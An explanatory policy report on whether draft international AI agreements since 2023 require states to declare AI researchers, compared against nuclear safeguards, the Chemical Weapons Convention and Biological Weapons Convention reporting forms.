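# Personnel declarations in draft international AI agreements since 2023

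## What a personnel declaration is and which AI agreement texts exist

A personnel declaration is a report that a state or organisation must make to an outside body about the people who do regulated work. Arms control agreements have long required states to report sites, materials and equipment. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted similar agreements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some drafts would cap the computation developers may use to train a system. Others would halt progress toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

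Most of these drafts concentrate on AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by only a few companies. But as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI also advances through better algorithms, and developers can test many new algorithms on very little hardware. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. The people able to do such research are few compared with these clusters, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, which raises the question of whether states should have to report them.

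The drafts would generally require states to register chips in detail, but not to list their researchers. Inspectors might interview or monitor researchers, or protect those who report violations. Scher's paper comes closest to requiring a list, suggesting that high-risk organisations and individuals declare themselves.

### How verification by declaration works

In the best-known case, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, starting from what each state reports about itself. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the state supplies the great majority of the information the agency uses, including accounts of nuclear material, advance notice of transfers and the design of facilities. Inspectors then visit sites to verify the reports, as the IAEA explains in *Verification and other safeguards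 activities*, and to look for activities the state left out. Analysts at headquarters also use scientific papers, operators' publications, commercial satellite images and a very small amount of information that other states or organisations volunteer. If the sources disagree, the agency raises the discrepancy with the state.

Specialists distinguish between a declaration's correctness, meaning that its entries are accurate, and its completeness, meaning that nothing is missing. Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors can visit a declared warehouse but don't know where to find an undeclared one. The standard example is Iraq. A timeline by the US Department of Energy (2021) records that the IAEA uncovered the country's covert weapons programme in 1991, and that the agency's board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspectors should verify both correctness and completeness. The IAEA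 has acknowledged in its Bulletin that it cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates closely.

The 2024 results reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* illustrate how slow this is. That year, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the additional protocol in force. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states, but for 61 it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

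A declaration about AI researchers would face the same two tests. An inspector could check correctness by visiting an office and asking to see the people it lists. Checking completeness would require other evidence, such as author names on papers, conference programmes, hiring records or a tip from a whistleblower, and some of that evidence disappears when a laboratory stops publishing. People are also harder to account for than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and balance from one report to the next, because a researcher can resign, move abroad or do part of the work at home.

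### Three levels of detail

Take an invented laboratory, Harbour Street, which trains large language models and employs 140 people.

The least detailed report is a facility declaration, which covers sites, equipment or activities but not individual staff. It is not strictly a personnel declaration, but it is the baseline for comparing them. For Harbour Street, the state would report the building's address, its 6,000 AI chips, and their use for training language models. The verifying body, whether an international agency, a coalition's technical body or another state, would then know where to send inspectors and what they should count, but not whether 20 or 400 people work in the building.

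An aggregate headcount gives numbers without names, perhaps by role or site. A laboratory might declare 140 staff, of whom 45 develop training methods, 25 keep the computers running and 70 do other work. Such figures become useful when the verifying body compares one year with the next. If the number developing training methods falls from 45 to 12 while the chips stay where they were, inspectors have reason to ask where the 33 specialists went, because they may have moved to a secret project. But the laboratory could easily hide a transfer by replacing its ten best researchers with ten new graduates, because the figure would still be 45.

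A named list identifies individuals. The list for Harbour Street might begin "Maria Lindqvist, training methods, employed since 2023" and have 45 entries, or 140. Inspectors can use it to choose whom to interview. Without it, they might meet only the people managers put forward. They can also follow Lindqvist when she changes employer, ask about her if she disappears from every list, and look for omissions by comparing the list with the names on recent papers.

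A foreign intelligence service could use a list of names to find people to recruit or threaten, and a rival company could use it to poach staff. Scher warns more generally that bad actors could misuse the systems that verify research restrictions for political repression and surveillance. The length of the list would depend heavily on whom it had to cover. Scher's figures range from thousands, for the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and everyone employed at AI chip companies. The list would also become much less useful if AI systems came to do most AI research, since a covert project would then need computing power but hardly any experts.

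### Declaring, interviewing, monitoring and obliging

A verifying body can have access to researchers whom nobody has declared. Suppose inspectors arrive at Harbour Street and ask to speak to whoever runs the training team. They may well learn Lindqvist's name, but the state did not have to supply it beforehand, and they could equally have found it on a paper. Scher proposes such interviews for high-risk researchers, meaning people whose skills or current work make them relatively likely to contribute to banned research, and suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct.

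Monitoring continuously tracks what people do. Scher's examples include activity-logging software on researchers' work devices, overseen by inspectors, and embedded auditors who would work full time inside an organisation. An employer could in principle identify staff in such software by number, so that Lindqvist's work could be reviewed without the employer disclosing her name.

Duties, by contrast, bind the researchers themselves. A law might forbid Lindqvist to work on certain algorithms, under threat of prison, whether or not her name was on any list. In one treaty draft, a duty comes close to a declaration. *Article IX*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each state to have a domestic agency penalise restricted research and maintain "awareness of and relationships with" researchers in adjacent areas. The agency would surely keep a file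 of names, but the stated purpose of the contact is to tell researchers which work is off limits, and a file that stays with a national agency is not a declaration to a verifying body.

Attestations are a borderline case of personnel declarations. In Scher's version, several employees from different divisions (for example, five or more) would periodically sign a statement that their organisation is not doing or planning banned research. The verifying body would receive the names of these employees as witnesses to the organisation's activities, but would not learn who else works there.

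A state could accept some of these measures and refuse others. It might give inspectors a list of names but no right to interview the people on it. If it instead allowed interviews without providing a list, it would keep some control over which witnesses the inspectors knew about.

### The texts

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, set the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation sets it at 10²³, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10²⁵, ten thousand times Miotti and Wasil's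 figure. A 2024 proposal for a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues uses levels of risk instead. Scholefield and colleagues end their paper with their own treaty proposal.

Two texts from late 2025 seek a halt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which contains Article IX, appeared in September on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November, a team at MIRI published a longer agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, the first modelled on Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

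The remaining texts are verification studies, which contain no treaty articles and examine how one party could become confident that another is complying with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concentrates on detecting covert violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude with their government against the verifier. Akash Wasil and colleagues published an earlier study in 2024, and Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford published a long one in 2025. Scher's 2026 paper, with 28 candidate mechanisms, is the most recent.

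| Date | Author | Type | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | Treaty text | Ban AI development above a computing threshold |
| 2024 | PauseAI | Policy proposal | Regulate the largest training runs and most capable systems |
| 2024 | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Treaty outline | Move risky development to a joint laboratory and prohibit the riskiest |
| 2024 | Wasil and colleagues | Verification study | Survey ways to detect violations |
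| By early 2025 | Bilge | Treaty text | Set computing limits and create a joint safety laboratory |
| March 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues | Review and treaty outline | Audit large models, with power to pause development |
| June 2025 | Scher and Thiergart | Verification study | Catalogue verification mechanisms |
| July 2025 | Baker and colleagues | Verification study | Check rules on large-scale development and deployment |
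| 2025 | Harack and colleagues | Verification study | Assess how states could verify AI agreements |
| September 2025 | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Treaty text | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Treaty text | Halt progress toward superintelligence until it is safe |
| June 2026 | Scher | Verification study | Check compliance with limits on AI research |

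No government wrote any of these texts. The September 2025 draft says that its writers are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, and it offers its text as an illustration. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. If a draft like this has no personnel declaration, that is weak evidence about what states would accept, because the omission mostly reflects what a few researchers thought to include.

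### Adopted instruments and government proposals

The most prominent AI treaty that governments have adopted, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains no personnel declaration. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This excludes much of what frontier researchers do. Parties must report periodically under Article 24, but on the steps they have taken to apply the convention. They must also submit a "declaration", but this is a statement of how they will deal with private companies. The closest provision to one on AI staff is Article 20, under which states promote expert skills among those responsible for identifying and preventing risks. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at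 least three from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union completed on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

News accounts of the main government initiatives of 2026 mention no personnel declaration either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, whose title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, is a set of voluntary commitments by six American companies, not an agreement between states (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as leaving the companies to police themselves. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders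 presented on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal AI department, but it is proposed domestic law (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The closest to a treaty is a joint statement of 22 September by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and consideration of a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign, though the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

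## What nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements say about people

Draft AI agreements borrow many of their ideas from weapons agreements already in force, and some cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent for interviewing researchers. Under the weapons agreements, states report buildings, equipment and materials, but only the biological weapons forms include a question on staff numbers, and no negotiated text requires a routine list of the people who do the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a written right to interview staff, but the nuclear protocol cited in the AI drafts does not.

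### Chemical weapons: interviews without a staff list

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, starting with states' declarations. Article III requires each state to declare every chemical weapons production facility it has had since 1 January 1946 and whether it has transferred or received production equipment in that time. The state must also submit a plan for destroying the facilities.

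Paragraph 1(d) of Article III comes closest to covering research. A state must declare the precise location, nature and general scope of activities of any facility that it designed, built or used since 1946 primarily to develop chemical weapons, including laboratories and test sites. The paragraph does not require the state to report who worked at these facilities or how many people did.

Article VI covers civilian industry. Each state must declare "relevant chemicals and facilities" within 30 days of the convention taking effect for that state, and every year after that. Some of these declarations include aggregate national data, which give totals for chemicals but don't count the chemists who work with them. The convention also requires a state to report the chemical name, structural formula and any registry number of each riot control agent it holds, such as tear gas, and to report any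 change within 30 days.

Once on site, however, inspectors have the right to interview "any facility personnel" to establish relevant facts, under paragraph 46 in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

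Inspectors' right to interview employees comes with conditions that favour the state. Its representatives sit in on the interview and may object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that a question is relevant, the team must submit it to the state in writing, and the state answers instead of the employee. Inspectors may record in their report that the state refused an interview or blocked an answer, along with any explanation it gave. If cooperation fell short, the OPCW's Director-General asks the state for clarification and takes any remaining doubts to the Executive Council, the body of member states that supervises the organisation.

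An AI agreement with the same rules would let inspectors at Harbour Street, the invented laboratory of the previous section, ask to speak to Maria Lindqvist. A government official would be in the room while she answered, which would make it hard for her to disclose a secret project. If she had resigned a month earlier, the inspectors might have no right to question her, because paragraph 46 covers only a facility's personnel. The convention allows wider interviews only after an alleged chemical attack, when inspectors may also question victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff (Part XI, paragraph 21, in Acts Online's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*).

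Inspectors might obtain a staff list during a visit. Paragraph 47 lets them examine any documents and records they consider relevant, and paragraph 46 requires the state to supply information needed for the inspection. But they would already have to be on the site, so a list obtained this way would not lead them to an undeclared laboratory.

The annex requires the OPCW to name its inspectors. Under paragraph 1, the organisation's secretariat had to send all member states the names, nationalities and ranks of the inspectors and assistants it proposed, with a description of their qualifications and experience. Each state could reject anyone on the list within 30 days without giving a reason. A state can still object to an inspector later, but it cannot have anyone removed from an inspection team once the OPCW has notified it of that inspection. Under paragraph 32(f), the notification must also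 name the inspectors. These paragraphs do not require anyone to name the chemists whom the inspectors will meet.

### Nuclear safeguards: what the texts contain

The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements, based on the model INFCIRC/153, deal with nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, based on the 1997 model INFCIRC/540, extends reporting to the research and industry around that material. Both models appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

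Under the first model, a state describes each nuclear facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and gives the name and address the facility uses for business (paragraph 43). The state also explains which parts of the organisation are responsible for tracking nuclear material (paragraph 44). For material held elsewhere, such as in a university, it gives "the user's name and address" (paragraph 49). The user might occasionally be a single person, but the entry is meant to tell the agency where the material is and whom to contact about it.

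The Additional Protocol is a closer parallel to an agreement on AI research because it covers work that involves no nuclear material. Under Article 2.a(i), a state must give the location and a general description of research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from processing uranium to handling spent fuel. This covers research "carried out anywhere" that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf. For private research, Article 2.b(i) obliges the state only to make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns uranium enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of radioactive waste. States submit the first report within 180 days and an update by 15 May each year.

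The definition excludes theoretical and basic scientific research (Article 18). This exclusion may do little harm for nuclear weapons, since a state still needs large plants to turn a theory into a bomb. But AI researchers need little hardware to test a new algorithm, so an AI agreement that copied the exclusion could miss some of the work that its drafters most want to restrict.

None of these research provisions calls for the names or number of staff. The protocol does require a "description of the scale of operations" at places that carry out any activity listed in its first annex (Article 2.a(iv)). *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, explains that this annex was meant to cover chokepoints in the fuel cycle. A state could describe scale partly by workforce size, but Article 2 does not require it to. *States’ Obligations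 Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a summary for the US Congress, lists research, buildings, mines, trade in equipment and ten-year plans among the things states must report, but does not list staff.

There is one narrow exception. If the agency suspects that a workshop across the road from a declared enrichment plant is connected to it, Article 2.b(ii) lets the agency ask the state for a general description of what happens there and for "the identity of the person or entity" doing it. The state might name a company that makes pumps there, or an individual engineer. It must make every reasonable effort to answer, but it has no duty to volunteer the information. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, identifies this as the protocol's only reference to "persons" in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008). Unlike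 a list of names, the provision can't alert the agency to people whose workplaces it might not know, because the agency has to identify the place first.

Article 6, which sets out what inspectors may do when they visit, doesn't mention interviews either. At a declared research location, they may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, and examine relevant production and shipping records. They may also use "other objective measures" that have proved technically feasible, if the agency's Board of Governors has agreed to them and the agency has consulted the state. That phrase fits instruments better than conversations, though one could argue that it covers interviews. At a location the agency picks outside the places the state has declared, inspectors start with environmental samples alone. They may look around or measure radiation only if the samples don't settle the question.

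The protocols in force leave countries little room to vary the terms, because the IAEA Board of Governors asked that each one contain all the measures in the Model Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional* (2005), which has applied to thirteen European Union states since April 2004, repeats the model's provisions on research, identity and inspection almost word for word. It offers AI drafters no legal precedent for interviewing researchers.

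### Nuclear safeguards: what happens in practice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does interview people, and its founding treaty, the Statute, gives it some basis for doing so. Article XII.A.6 grants inspectors access at all times to places, to data and to any person whose occupation involves safeguarded materials, equipment or facilities. Goldschmidt argues that this right should prevail over any safeguards agreement, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires those agreements to be "in accordance with the Statute". But he writes that the agency's staff have in practice felt unable to use it.

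François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Iran, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was still under negotiation. He observed that the model Additional Protocol does not list interviews with scientists among the agency's verification activities, but thought they could count as information-gathering under the basic safeguards agreement. Both arguments base the right to interview on something other than the Additional Protocol.

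The agency seems not to have considered the right secure. In September 2005 it told its Board that, because of Iran's past concealment, it needed measures "beyond the formal requirements" of both agreements, including access to individuals. In February 2006 the Board asked Iran for such measures in a non-binding resolution. The Security Council later backed the request in binding resolutions but did not define the measures.

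The agency needed Iran's consent to interview people. It wanted to question those who had worked with the Physics Research Centre, which was based at Lavisan-Shian from 1989 to 1998 and had tried to buy equipment that could be used to enrich uranium. In 2005 Iran did not let it interview two officials involved in these purchases, and according to Goldschmidt, it had still not interviewed one of them in May 2008. In August 2005 the agency also asked to meet the past and present heads of a project at Gchine. It met only the current head, who had taken over in 2002 and so could not give a first-hand account of the project's earlier years.

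Even when the agency got its interview, the result could be nearly worthless. Goldschmidt describes meetings held months or years after the request, in a government office, perhaps through a local interpreter, with several officials present and the state probably recording on video. Some of this would be legal under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is the one agreement with a written right to interview staff, but it also gives the state the right to have representatives in the room, which makes the interviews less useful.

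Inspectors have good reasons to want access to people. In a history of 1990s safeguards from PNNL, an American national laboratory, one veteran recalls that inspectors in Iraq and elsewhere found oddities they could not have understood without people who had been there at the time. Another agrees that individuals were key, but adds that inspectors have to find the right ones. A list of names would help them do that. Goldschmidt gives another reason, which applies even more strongly to AI. Much research towards a nuclear weapon involves no nuclear material, so environmental samples may reveal nothing. Inspectors are then left with equipment, documents and the memories of the people who did the work.

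Goldschmidt proposed a temporary extra protocol for states that the IAEA had found to be violating their safeguards agreements. Such a state would have to identify the people and organisations that had carried out fuel cycle research since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also have to give inspectors access to individuals within 24 hours for interviews, at work or elsewhere. Inspectors could bring their own interpreters and record the interviews. The measures would end once the IAEA's Board confirmed that the outstanding questions were resolved.

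This would amount to a named list, and a long one for a country with a large nuclear industry. But Goldschmidt wanted it only for states that had already broken the rules, and he expected the Security Council to impose it if the state did not agree. He proposed no change for states in good standing. An AI agreement that routinely required such a list from every member would go further than Goldschmidt, a former head of nuclear safeguards, thought necessary for nuclear weapons.

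The International Atomic Energy Agency does routinely give states the names of its inspectors, as inspectors' names are given to states under the chemical treaty. Under paragraph 85 of INFCIRC/153, the agency gives a state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each inspector it proposes to send. States can use this information to obstruct the agency's work. In January 2007 Iran declined to approve ten replacement inspectors and objected to 38 others whom it had previously accepted. The agency complained that this would reduce its flexibility and waste resources.

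### How a treaty between states reaches individuals

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only the states that join it, so Article VII requires them to apply its prohibitions to people through national law. Each state must prohibit people and organisations on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and must make such acts a crime. It must also extend that criminal law to its citizens abroad. A German chemist who makes a nerve agent in a country that has not joined the convention therefore still commits a crime under German law.

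Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to give the others legal assistance and to set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other members. States must also tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures they have adopted. The OPCW can therefore see whether a country has made chemical weapons work a crime, but Article VII does not require the country to report whom it has investigated or convicted.

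States can outlaw work on chemical weapons without a list of chemists, though a list is useful for detecting violations. An AI agreement could likewise make restricted research a crime everywhere without giving the verifying body any new way to find it.

National law can also make researchers come forward, as British nuclear regulations do. To meet its obligations under the Additional Protocol, the government has to know who is doing the relevant research. It probably knows some of these people, but *Additional protocol with the IAEA*, from the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that there may be others. The regulations require them to identify themselves so that they can provide information for the IAEA. This applies to people who do certain research on enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of highly radioactive waste, among others.

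This is the nearest existing precedent for Scher's suggestion that high-risk AI researchers declare themselves, but the duty is to come forward to national authorities. The protocol behind it requires Britain to report where the research takes place and what it is about, but not who does it, so a government could comply without sharing the researchers' names. Under an AI agreement, researchers might similarly register with their own government, which would report only the laboratories or the number of people registered. Other states would then have to trust that government to keep an honest register, unless inspectors could check it.

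National law can also keep information about staff from inspectors. The American statute on IAEA inspections, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars inspections under the relevant chapter from extending to "personnel data" unless the Additional Protocol requires it. The same restriction covers research data, patents, prices and most financial data. Since the protocol requires almost no information about staff, inspectors have very little claim to personnel records.

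Congress wrote a protection for information about researchers into the law on nuclear inspections that the United States had agreed to host. That is better evidence of what governments will accept than the absence of the subject from the AI drafts. It is also awkward for an AI agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, with the United States and China leading the coalition. American negotiators could agree to report on researchers in a new treaty, and Congress could change the law to match, but they would be asking American companies to disclose information that Congress has deliberately protected in the nuclear case.

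### Biological weapons: the closest model of a headcount

The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime. In 1986 its members instead agreed to exchange information each year on standard forms, known as confidence-building measures. The forms cover subjects including laboratories with the highest level of containment, national legislation and biological defence work, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil society network. Members have revised them twice, at the Third and Seventh Review Conferences, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) records.

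States report the number of staff in their defence programmes by category, without names. The forms are the closest existing model for the aggregate headcount described in the previous section. The numbers matter because the convention allows defensive work, such as developing vaccines, which requires many of the same skills as making a weapon. A foreign government may therefore want to know whether a neighbour's programme employs 30 people or 3,000, and whether it has suddenly grown.

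The forms are due on 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* tells states that filing late is much better than not filing at all, which suggests that it is hard to get them to take part. *BWC confidence-building measures* draws on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations. It says the forms have been of limited value because of low participation, doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of them.

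These weaknesses matter a great deal for a headcount, because its value lies in comparing one year with the next. If Harbour Street's country reported its AI researchers this way, an analyst abroad could notice a sudden drop only if the country had filed in both years and let others read its forms. Even then, the analyst could not send an inspector to find out where the missing specialists had gone, and would have to rely on diplomacy or intelligence. The biological forms are a precedent for asking states to count their specialists, but not for verifying the counts.

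States are still trying to improve the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building forms. A working group on strengthening the convention scheduled confidence-building and transparency for discussion on two days in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The BioWeapons Prevention Project concludes from the forms that reporting should cover only the most relevant information, because the important parts otherwise get lost. By that standard, a count of a few thousand frontier AI researchers would be more useful than a count of every software engineer in the country.

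The UN Security Council once demanded that Iraq list its weapons staff by name, but it did so through coercion rather than a negotiated treaty.

| Agreement | Level of personnel detail | Interview right | Duty on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Facility declaration; the OPCW names its inspectors | Yes, with state representatives present (Verification Annex, Part II, paragraph 46) | States must make banned acts a crime, including for citizens abroad (Article VII) |
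| IAEA Statute | None | Access to people whose work involves safeguarded items (Article XII.A.6), but the agency has hesitated to use it | None in the article on inspections |
| IAEA safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) | Facility declaration, with a user's name and address for material held elsewhere; the IAEA names its inspectors | None spelled out; Nicoullaud infers one from information-gathering | None directly |
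| Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) | Facility declaration covering research; identity of a "person or entity" on request (Article 2.b(ii)) | None in the text; interviews have depended on consent | None directly; British regulations make some researchers come forward |
| Biological Weapons Convention forms | Aggregate headcount of defence staff by category | None | None in the forms, which cover national legislation |

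## Treaty drafts built on computing limits, 2023 to 2025

Andrea Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil drafted an AI treaty in November 2023, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare AI chips much as they now declare nuclear material or chemicals. They would also report anyone they suspected of building banned systems, but not ordinary AI researchers. Four other proposals from 2023 to 2025 also rely on computing limits or on risk controls tied to them. None of the five requires a personnel declaration, and the closest provision is a rule about what cloud companies must find out about their customers.

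### The compute-cap treaty

Article II of *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* sets two limits on the computation used to develop an AI system. The lower limit, the Danger Threshold, starts at 10²¹ FLOP. Developers could exceed it if they followed safety rules, for example on information security and outside audits. The upper limit, the Moratorium Threshold, starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above it. Paragraph 4 also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they need.

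Article V contains the main reporting duty, under which each state would "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. This is a facility declaration. For Harbour Street, the invented laboratory with 6,000 chips and 140 employees, the state would report the number and location of the chips but not the employees. Paragraph 3 covers both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, because it requires a procedure that lets inspectors verify the hardware at declared sites and detect secret sites.

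Miotti and Wasil do not say how many chips make a large concentration. They define advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a single chip could reach 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. The definition therefore excludes very little, and the scope of the duty depends almost entirely on the word "large". Article I leaves a second gap by counting only 32-bit operations. Developers now train mostly at 16-bit precision or lower, so a laboratory could argue that most of its training did not count.

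Under the treaty, states would later negotiate a protocol for "investigation by independent evaluators within their borders" (Article V) and an international agency to verify compliance (Article VI). Miotti and Wasil did not carry over the Chemical Weapons Convention's right to interview a facility's staff or its requirement that states criminalize banned acts, and they let each state choose "appropriate measures" of enforcement.

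Paragraph 5 of Article II would require a state to tell the UN Security Council whenever "an individual or group is suspected" of developing or using highly dangerous AI, or of trying to. Such a report might well name people, but it is not a personnel declaration, because it concerns suspected offenders rather than the people who do regulated work. It need not show how many people work at a given site. The paragraph sets no standard of evidence and gives the suspect no right to reply. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier AI, could veto any action the Council proposed in response.

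Article VIII would also require states to report evidence of dangerous AI development and suspected breaches of the treaty, and civilian AI developers to share such evidence. The treaty does not define "developer". If the word means a company, the duty falls on Harbour Street's management. If it also covers individuals, Maria Lindqvist, who develops training methods there, would have to report her colleagues. The first reading seems more natural because the same article has states set up a communication channel for developers.

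The article also requires "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers. Article I defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development, so a cleaner or a chip supplier would qualify, as would Lindqvist. But the definition only covers reports to the state where the work is happening or to a trusted international agency. If Harbour Street were secretly working for its own government, reporting to the state would mean telling the government behind the work. The international agency might not exist yet, since states would only have promised to negotiate about creating one. If Lindqvist went to a journalist or a foreign government instead, the treaty would not oblige anyone to protect her.

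A second version of the paper appeared on 28 September 2025 under Miotti's name alone. Its articles, including both thresholds, match the 2023 text, and the introduction still dates a 2023 statement by AI experts to "earlier this year". Miotti added nothing about researchers, although several verification studies had by then discussed staff as possible witnesses.

### Four other proposals

Miotti and Wasil also borrowed from Tolga Bilge's earlier Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023). As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rules therefore apply to training runs. They say the treaty would also set up an international commission, but they mention no report on staff. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for a similar combination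 of computing thresholds, a shared safety laboratory and a commission "responsible for monitoring treaty compliance", and does not mention personnel either.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international institution a monopoly on advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a limit, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce the limit outside the consortium, member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs, and could add a "chip directory" and export controls on chips and the equipment to make them.

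Scientists in the consortium would undergo "strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring" and sign secrecy agreements, and they could be imprisoned for breaking those agreements. Non-compete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper by Miotti and Wasil, likewise calls for the consortium to have security clearances and strict access policies.

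A consortium like this would hold far more information about individuals than the compute-cap treaty would produce. But the information would be about its own employees, much as the nuclear and chemical agencies name their inspectors but not the people they inspect. The consortium would hold a great deal of information about Lindqvist if she joined it, but no state would have to report her if she stayed at Harbour Street and worked below the limit.

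Hausenloy and colleagues cite a doubtful precedent for lifestyle monitoring. They write that the IAEA monitors scientists at nuclear facilities, including their finances, psychological fitness and personal connections, to identify insider threats, but nothing in the safeguards agreements gives the agency this power. Their example of the Manhattan Project is more useful. The United States kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. They present this as evidence that the consortium could keep its secrets, but it also suggests that a state could hide a very large workforce from a verifying body, which counts against relying on facilities alone.

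Hausenloy and colleagues concede that researchers would not all have to move to one site, because much of the work can be done remotely. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. A list of sites gives even less information about a workforce spread across several countries, with some staff working from home.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a plan to prevent extinction from AI "for at least 20 years". During its first phase, developers would need licences for models above a certain size, and governments would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. National regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. They would identify those individuals by investigating breaches, so they would not need a register of everyone in the field. Cloud companies would also have to check who their customers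 are.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses the same kind of check. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory introduced the idea in 2024 in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which suggested that countries agree to halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control. In the full version of March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes set a computing threshold and audit the models above it. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause development. Unlike Bilge and the MAGIC proposal, their version makes no exception for an international laboratory.

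The proposal's main reporting rule concerns training runs. Cloud companies would "report the amount of compute consumed by their customers to a designated authority". The proposal also recommends Know-Your-Customer rules, a practice from banking. It discusses a version by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which cloud companies would report information about "a company, its personnel and intended use cases" and flag customers who fit a high-risk profile.

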